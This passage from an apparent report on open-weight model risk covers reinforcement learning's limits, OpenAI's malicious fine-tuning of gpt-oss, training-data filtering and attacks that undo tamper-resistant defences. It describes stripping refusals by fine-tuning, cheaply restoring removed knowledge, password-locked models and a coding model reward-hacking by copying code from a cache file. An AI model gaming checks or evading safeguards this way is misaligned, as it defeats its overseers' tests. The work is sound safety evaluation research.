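Training on fewer than 500 examples raised the combined score by 5.6 points at both model sizes. The smaller model solved over 40 per cent more exercises. Cyber-Zero's training set is nearly 20 times as large, but its models scored only three or four points higher. This suggests that the first few hundred good examples produce much of the gain, although the two sets also differ in quality, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of diminishing returns.

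The trained models still failed most of the harder exercises. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent on one of the two harder tests and from 5.0 to 10.0 per cent on the other. Cyber-Zero says that its training closes the gap between open and proprietary models, but that refers to exercises of this kind and to the proprietary models of 2025. Capture-the-flag exercises also have known solutions and nobody defending the system.

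Small models may gain more from further training than large models that have already been trained extensively. OpenAI found only a small improvement when it trained gpt-oss for cyber tasks.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only make a model give its best answers more often, rather than teaching it to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Their evidence is based on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

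If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model initially solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
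|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made this model much better for anyone who gets one attempt and worse for anyone who gets a hundred.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared real models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems. Other teams had trained the mathematics and programming models, and Yue and colleagues trained the image model. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run on mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

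A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using more than 100 small models trained from scratch. As reinforcement learning continued, the models kept getting more accurate on problems they could solve at all, but after about four passes through the data, the number of problems they solved within 16 attempts fell. Early in training, though, reinforcement learning improved this measure, raising the one-billion-parameter model's pass@16 (the share of problems solved within 16 attempts)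 from 34.5 to 45.1 per cent in the main comparison. That gain is compatible with either view, since 16 attempts may be too few to reveal everything the model could do before reinforcement learning.

Cursor, by contrast, reports that during Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score from K attempts improved on tasks outside the training set. Cursor concludes that training widened the range of problems the model could solve. The strength of this evidence against Yue and colleagues depends on K, because their curves cross only at tens or hundreds of attempts. An improvement in the best of eight attempts, for example, would be consistent with both conclusions.

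The kind of training may matter too. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models that write one answer to a self-contained problem, and they suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Composer 2 had both a large training budget and an environment to work in. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that arranging the training problems by difficulty can also take a model past the base model's limits. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its chance of success enough for it to start earning rewards on the harder one.

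The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for short mathematics and programming problems with 2025 methods. It is much less settled for long tasks.

Further training can make a model more dangerous by making it more reliable, even if it adds no new ability. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete fewer than one attack in a thousand. At 98 per cent per step, it will complete more than half. Real attackers can often retry a step, which reduces this effect, but training that only improved reliability could still move a model past a capability threshold.

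If the sceptical view is right, developers could also forecast the effect of reinforcement learning without doing any further training. They could let the unmodified model attempt each dangerous task a few hundred times and treat the share of tasks it solves at least once as a rough ceiling on the share that reinforcement learning could make it solve reliably. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, each of six training methods left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the forecast would probably overestimate what training can achieve.

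It would not cover distillation. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

### Where further training helps most

Improving a model's use of what it knows takes much less training than teaching it a subject. Qi, Nie and colleagues show the difference most clearly, because they controlled every stage of training. They took a one-billion-parameter model with 160 billion tokens of general pretraining and fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics questions with answers. It scored 6 per cent on a test of school mathematics. When they added 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mostly on mathematical text, before the same fine-tuning, the score rose to 21 per cent.

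That extra stage was nearly a third as long as the original pretraining, and it caused the model to start losing general knowledge. Mixing 8 billion tokens of general text into the 50 billion limited that loss and raised the mathematics score to 21.0 per cent, from 19.3 per cent with mathematical text alone. The benefit levelled off at around 32 billion tokens of mathematics.

Qi, Nie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not make up for a lack of continued pretraining. Without that stage, it sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone, and its benefit grew as they added mathematical text. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation: rewards are especially rare when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model. Cursor saw a related effect when it gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining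 on code. The copies that became better at predicting code earned higher rewards when all three went through the same reinforcement learning.

A model that knows a lot of biology but plans experiments badly may therefore need only a modest amount of further training to plan them well. A model that lacks the biology needs a large body of suitable text to train on, or a teacher model that has the knowledge.

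How much a model gains from further training also depends on how much training it has already had in the field. R1-Zero improved so much partly because DeepSeek started from a base model with no practice at answering questions. In the EvoLM experiments, reinforcement learning added less to models already trained for many passes over the fine-tuning examples, and the gains from reinforcement learning itself flattened after 4 to 8 passes or 50,000 to 100,000 examples. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large release. But like the train-before-test results, the pattern is a reason to distrust a low score in a field that a model's training neglected.

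Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, notes that these checks cost almost nothing and return the same score every time, while a trained judge only approximates what the trainer wants. Programming suits the method unusually well because trainers can create tasks artificially. In one technique that *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes, Cursor removes a feature from working software, has the model rebuild it, and checks the result with the software's existing tests. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2, and had to keep making them harder because the model had begun to solve most of the old ones.

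Even these checks had gaps. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, but a trainer who missed such shortcuts could produce a model that scores well in training and does poorly elsewhere.

Cyber tasks share many of programming's advantages, since a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Much of biology lacks them, because no program can confirm that a laboratory procedure would succeed, and an experiment can take weeks. Someone training a model for that work would have to rely on good answers from experts or a stronger model, or on a judge model whose errors the model being trained might learn to exploit.

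## Fine-tuning a model for harm before release to estimate the worst case

A developer can't know what outsiders will train its model to do, but it can try harmful training itself first. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, then tested how dangerous they had become. It calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, point out that recent open releases such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

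### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

That budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $4.2 million, so the attacker's budget ranges from a quarter of that cost to more than twice it. By the earlier argument about rebuilding costs, someone who can spend as much as the original run cost gains at most a factor of two from having the weights. A certificate that held against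 this attacker would therefore cover most of the budgets at which having the weights makes a large difference.

However, the seven-figure sum is the amount the attacker could spend. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing their own training used, and OpenAI left cost estimates for later work. The study therefore can't support a claim that gpt-oss is safe up to a specific dollar budget.

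To approximate the most sophisticated attackers, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning software that trains its own reasoning models. Few outsiders would have had anything as good in 2025. The study covered two of the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the "High" level and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to get it there. The study used a nearly finished version of the 120-billion-parameter model, so its scores differ slightly from those in the model card, which describes the released version.

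### Training for compliance and training for skill

OpenAI first trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The second kind of training aimed to add skill. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser, because its earlier research had found that browsing substantially raised biology scores. The training data combined public biology question sets with private ones, some written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

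In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore had o3, its closed reasoning model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Because OpenAI already knew each error, it could score gpt-oss correctly even if o3 would have struggled to find the same error. This avoids a problem that Greenblatt and colleagues found with training on a weaker model's answers. However, errors invented by a model may not resemble the ones people make in a laboratory.

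For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, including high-school and college-level ones, and gave it a command line, standard security tools and a browser. The company kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no sign that the model used the browser to cheat.

### Biology results

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, a version of o3 trained not to refuse, and competing open-weight models.

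| Test | Task | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About level |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
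| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

Some of these comparisons depend on which expert baseline OpenAI chose. The 80 per cent figure for Tacit Knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and according to OpenAI every model it tested beat that. The ProtocolQA result is less ambiguous because all the models also scored below the median expert's 42 per cent.

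Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing the model's refusals and adding browsing. The specialised training seems to have contributed less. Although it directly targeted protocol errors, the model was still worse than experts at finding them. Using more computing at test time, by having several copies of the model answer the same question and taking the most common answer, left scores about the same.

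SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. In its wider assessment, which included long design tasks and hands-on probing by experts, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. But METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, said o3 was close to that threshold. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, released the month before gpt-oss, as High in biology. So although gpt-oss stayed below the threshold, the margin may have been small.

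### Cybersecurity results

Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, but by less than the measurement uncertainty. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and by that measure the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. It rated four of them easy and one medium. Without hints, every model scored 0 per cent, so none could carry out a complete attack by itself. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but according to OpenAI's model card, no model solved any of the five even with hints. Differences between the versions of gpt-oss may explain the disagreement.

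The researchers tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and they had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

A real attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's pass@k scores:

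pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n = k^α

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the earlier one for pass@k. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. The fitted curve suggests the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues call this estimate naive, and it assumes the curve keeps its shape as attempts increase.

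Whether needing 367 attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. The paper notes that a well-resourced attacker could make that many while privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would risk detection by repeatedly attacking a live system.

The estimate also suggests that OpenAI's training left some of the model's ability unused. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it can already solve occasionally. A model that can solve three-quarters of the exercises given enough attempts should then have considerable room to improve at solving them the first time, but OpenAI's training produced little of that improvement. A better method might produce more, although the methods Yue and colleagues tested also fell well short of the possible improvement.

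### Why biology improved more

Most of the biology gain came from browsing and the removal of refusals, which added little or nothing in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4 per cent.

Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on many kinds of long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security exercises added little.

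Better training in ordinary office or programming work could fix those weaknesses, and the cyber scores might then rise without anyone training the model to attack anything. A developer that watches only for security training would miss this.

### What the training may have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their scores may be too low. Their training data was small and left out some skills entirely. It included many cryptography exercises but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers had improved results with software that tracks progress and assigns parts of a task to separate copies of the model.

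The study relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is better at improving reasoning than at adding facts. OpenAI had filtered some material on biological and other weapons out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that continued pretraining on the missing documents might raise the scores further.

Other kinds of modification remain largely unexamined, in this study and elsewhere. Casper and colleagues mention model merging, distillation, and pruning (deleting some of a model's weights). They also report that results can change considerably with the training settings and data. There is no standard procedure yet for deciding which combinations developers need to test.

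The comparison with open rivals has a different weakness because the models were not modified equally. OpenAI did not apply MFT to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, and it mostly tested them without a browser. As a partial substitute, it tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek-R1. The published scores still understate what someone could get from the rivals. That probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the bias works against OpenAI's case for release.

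### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method before it ran the final experiments. METR first saw a draft based on malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, a smaller closed model, along with details of the training tasks and records of the tests. METR later checked its recommendations against the published study. It did not rerun the experiments or judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

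OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR's own count of how many OpenAI carried out is below.

| Subject | Urgent recommendations carried out | All recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more capability out of the model | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
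| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists among the changes it made but METR considers only partly addressed.

The review improved the study in ways that affect the results. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, which made it important to the High decision. An earlier version of the test overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also recommended the training on inserted protocol errors. OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered urgent. It declined, among others, a proposal to use best-of-several selection throughout the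 tests, which it expected to add little.

METR and OpenAI still disagreed over thresholds. METR asked what would make a model qualify as High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that the decision is holistic. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them, or how it had recorded them.

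This is a serious gap because the claim that a model is safe within a budget means that C(M, B) < T, and OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about C(M, B) but not the value of T. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts on one biology test and trailed them on others. A rule that required a model to beat experts on every test would place it below High, but a rule based on average performance might not. Outsiders can't tell which rule OpenAI used, so they have to trust its conclusion.

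METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. It also noted that OpenAI's threat model leaves out attackers who start from a version that a richer company has already retrained.

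### Inkling and the rarity of such tests

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

Thinking Machines, a US AI company, has since published a second, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how it tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. The company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

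This is a weaker test than OpenAI's, although Thinking Machines describes it as a study of worst-case capabilities, because the company trained the models to comply and did not try to make them more skilled. The result applies to someone who downloads Inkling and removes the refusals, which is the cheapest and most common kind of misuse. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can afford to collect specialised data and run reinforcement learning. The company also describes the outcome without giving scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to their rivals or to any threshold.

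Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines arranged for FAR.AI to test it for weapons and cyber capabilities and for three other outside organisations to examine different risks. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open models. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

A survey from RAND, a US research organisation, suggests that most developers do considerably less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, designed mostly for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" practices and report checking 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria numbered PE1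 to PE4, and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both this survey and the earlier review, so the two are not fully independent. Inkling came out after the survey's cutoff.

### How much a low score after fine-tuning proves

Write m for the score a developer gets after malicious fine-tuning with budget B. Apart from luck in a particular run,

m ≤ C(M, B).

Like the score from an ordinary test, m is only a lower bound. If m stays below the threshold T, the developer has an estimate of the worst case, but how useful that estimate is depends on how well the developer fine-tuned the model for harm.

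OpenAI's attempt was good by the standards of 2025. The company had better staff and software than almost any attacker, received outside advice on where to put more effort, and tried several methods that failed. An ordinary criminal group with the same budget would probably have done worse.

But C(M, B) is the best result anyone can get, and a popular model attracts many people. Suppose that 50 teams try to push a model over the threshold, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real teams copy each other's methods, so their chances are not independent. Still, one team's failure is much weaker evidence that 50 teams would all fail than that one team would, and a successful team can share its model with everybody else.

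A developer also has an incentive to make only a half-hearted attempt, because that gives a reassuring score. Publishing the method for outsiders to criticise helps counter this incentive. The developer could also test its training method first on a password-locked model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, where it knows how much hidden ability the method should recover. If the method failed to recover that ability, its results on other models would be poor evidence.

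Because nobody can rule out a better attempt, the distance between m and T matters. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively for open-weight models, since they lose control of them after release. For gpt-oss, the distance was large in cybersecurity. The model never completed a simulated attack unaided, so slightly better training was unlikely to make it a capable attacker. Developers of newer models can't assume the same distance, since by October 2026 GLM-5.3 was turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks without any malicious fine-tuning.

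In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss came close to o3, which was itself close to the High level. A modest improvement in training might have been enough to bring gpt-oss to that level, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much improvement was needed without the threshold the company used.

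## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, or making it hard to restore

A developer whose model comes close to a danger threshold after harmful fine-tuning can try to widen the margin before release. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or alter the finished model so that further training restores the ability only slowly. Someone with unlimited resources could defeat either approach, so it is more useful to measure how many training steps and how much computing and data that would take.

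### Filtering the training data

The most detailed public evidence on filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents about dangerous biology removed.

The filter has two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier separated hazardous subjects from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training the model, and the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100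 processors.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a final, more specialised stage, and included a good deal of harmless science. Scores on general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text might still have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

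The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a modified version of the WMDP biology questions. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance in that format. When they could see all the options, they scored somewhat better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model.

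The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The models remained resistant throughout, whereas defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. The effect of filtering can therefore survive the ordinary customisation that accidentally weakens refusals.

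Ten thousand steps is still a small budget. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06 per cent of the model's original training data, so the experiment covers computing budgets only up to roughly 1/1,800 of what was used to build the model.

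O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand for little more money. They think finding good training text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable training text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Their experiment does not measure this expense or effort because they already had a collection of text. That text was also a fairly harmless stand-in, and dangerous text may be harder to assemble.

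### When someone supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use facts missing from its training data if they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject even when the prompt contains the answer. The two defences complement each other, and models with both held up best across the individual attacks. But none of the protected models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

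How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. If a search tool can find them, so can a person without a model, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but less convincing for combining many documents and diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment, where a capable model might help most.

The team also tried teaching the model false biology instead of only withholding the real thing. They had another model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough about the subject to guess better.

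### Two cases in which filtering did little

OpenAI took a milder approach with gpt-oss. It reused a filter for weapons material from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They used the same data to train both models to stop refusing. If cutting the biology data had worked, gpt-oss should have fallen behind on biology, but it did not.

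Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering had brought no easy gain in safety, but that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is reasonable if the model already knows most of what the missing text would have taught it, though that would itself be worrying. The comparison is also weak evidence about stricter filters. If a fact appears in 40 documents and a developer deletes half of them, the model can still learn it from the other 20. The comparison tested only the effect of halving the biology text, so it doesn't show what the separate weapons filter achieved.

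The other case is Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how robust this exclusion was in the 7-billion-parameter version.

They fine-tuned the model on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 and would cost less than $2 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the model predicted the sequences of an unseen species about as well as the harmless sequences from its original training. An attacker could therefore train on close relatives without having sequences from every missing species. More distant relatives helped much less. When the researchers held out a whole genus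 (a group of related species), 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no clear difference in another.

They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations in human viruses by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, or about $58 of computing at the same price. That is close to the score of a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

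A simple statistical readout of Evo 2's internal calculations reached 0.159 without fine-tuning. Much of the relevant information was evidently already in the model, although its ordinary output didn't show it. The developers had cited the low original score as evidence that the exclusion worked.

These correlations are weak even after recovery, and Wei and colleagues do not think the model is a real-world threat in its present form. They present evidence against relying on filtering alone, but do not claim that filtering is useless.

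### Why filtering works in some cases and fails in others

How much data is removed seems to affect whether filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that touched on their subject, along with much harmless text. OpenAI removed only part of its biology data. In a review of these studies, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but fails for narrower topics, and they count Evo 2 among the narrower cases. Its training data excluded a very large set of viruses, but the model still learned from the genomes of many other forms of life, and some of what it learned apparently carried over to the excluded viruses.

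The cost of replacement data also differs, and this may explain more than the breadth of the filter does. Wei and colleagues took their sequences from a public repository that holds over 10 million examples from viruses that infect people, so nobody had to write or check them. If anyone can download the filtered material in an afternoon, even a thorough filter adds only a few dollars to the cost of restoring the knowledge.

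Filtering also appears to remove facts better than habits. In other studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from what they call propensities. A scientific detail appears in few documents, so deleting them can keep a model from learning it. A propensity such as rudeness or readiness to comply needs no exact information and can emerge from almost any text. General reasoning is probably hard to filter out for the same reason. Three of OpenAI's four biology tests measure planning or finding faults in laboratory work, and a model may learn much of that skill from ordinary scientific text.

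Cybersecurity is the hardest case for filtering. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive work, because both draw on the same knowledge. A model that cannot recognise an exploitable flaw is also poor at repairing one. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into attacks, and removing documents about attacks from the training data would leave in place the programming ability this requires.

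Nobody knows how the effectiveness of these methods changes with model size. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology test, and O'Brien and colleagues did not build it to compete with leading models. A larger model may learn a subject from fewer examples, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses could matter more. It may also work out missing facts from those left in its training data. Casper and colleagues list both as unsolved problems, and according to the Forum post, there is no known rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

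### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Developers have to filter the training data before an expensive training run, and they may discover afterwards that the filtering failed. Unlearning would be cheaper because developers apply it to the finished model. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, short fine-tuning runs recovered most of what six unlearning methods had appeared to remove.

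Many of these methods disrupt the model's access to its knowledge without removing that knowledge. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains the model so that its internal calculations on harmful text look like random noise, while its behaviour on other text stays the same. A little further training may give the model another way to access the same information.

TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, tries to anticipate that training. Its developers presented it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They first apply an unlearning method much like RepNoise. They then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the original weights so that the attack produces a less harmful model. In simplified form, if θ stands for the weights, the method looks for the θ that minimises

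average harm of attack(θ) + λ × loss of ordinary ability in θ.

The average covers the simulated attacks, and λ sets how much priority the developer gives to keeping the model useful. In effect, TAR searches for weights from which harmful training works poorly. TAR's developers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in a test with 28 different attacks.

### How small changes reversed the claims

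In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both defences on the models the developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defences could withstand.

The researchers repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's score.

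RepNoise had a similar weakness. The original tests always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the most successful attack made the protected model about as harmful as the original Llama 2 at two of the three settings in the main results. The paper that introduced RepNoise had already reported that the defence was very sensitive. At the same setting, it survived three passes through the data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

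If a defence fails in one run out of five, an attacker can keep trying until it fails, which takes five runs on average. The defence therefore multiplies the computing cost by about five, from $20 to $100 if each run costs $20. The worst-case score C(M, B) depends on the best run rather than the average over many runs, which describes what happens to a typical user.

Replacing the TAR developers' own training program with a widely used one also made the attacks more reliable, as did slightly changing the training schedule. Qi and colleagues found that TAR had mostly made the first steps of training unstable. The knowledge was still in the model, and a training run that got past those steps could recover it.

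One version of TAR failed without any further training. It scored about 25 per cent on the standard test, no better than guessing. But it scored above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or another model read its answers.

The developers had meanwhile found that many biology-related examples had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary ability. They released a corrected version, which no longer had this weakness but was worse at harmless biology. It often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The damage went beyond biology, as these scores show.

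| Test | Llama 3 8B, unprotected | With corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |

In the last row, training the model to lose one kind of dangerous knowledge apparently weakened its refusals on other subjects, which is a problem for a safety method.

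Qi and colleagues suggest rating a model's resistance to modification the way laboratories rate safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could be just as narrow, and would have to state which kinds of modification, how much computing power and how many attempts it covers.

### Newer defences and attacks

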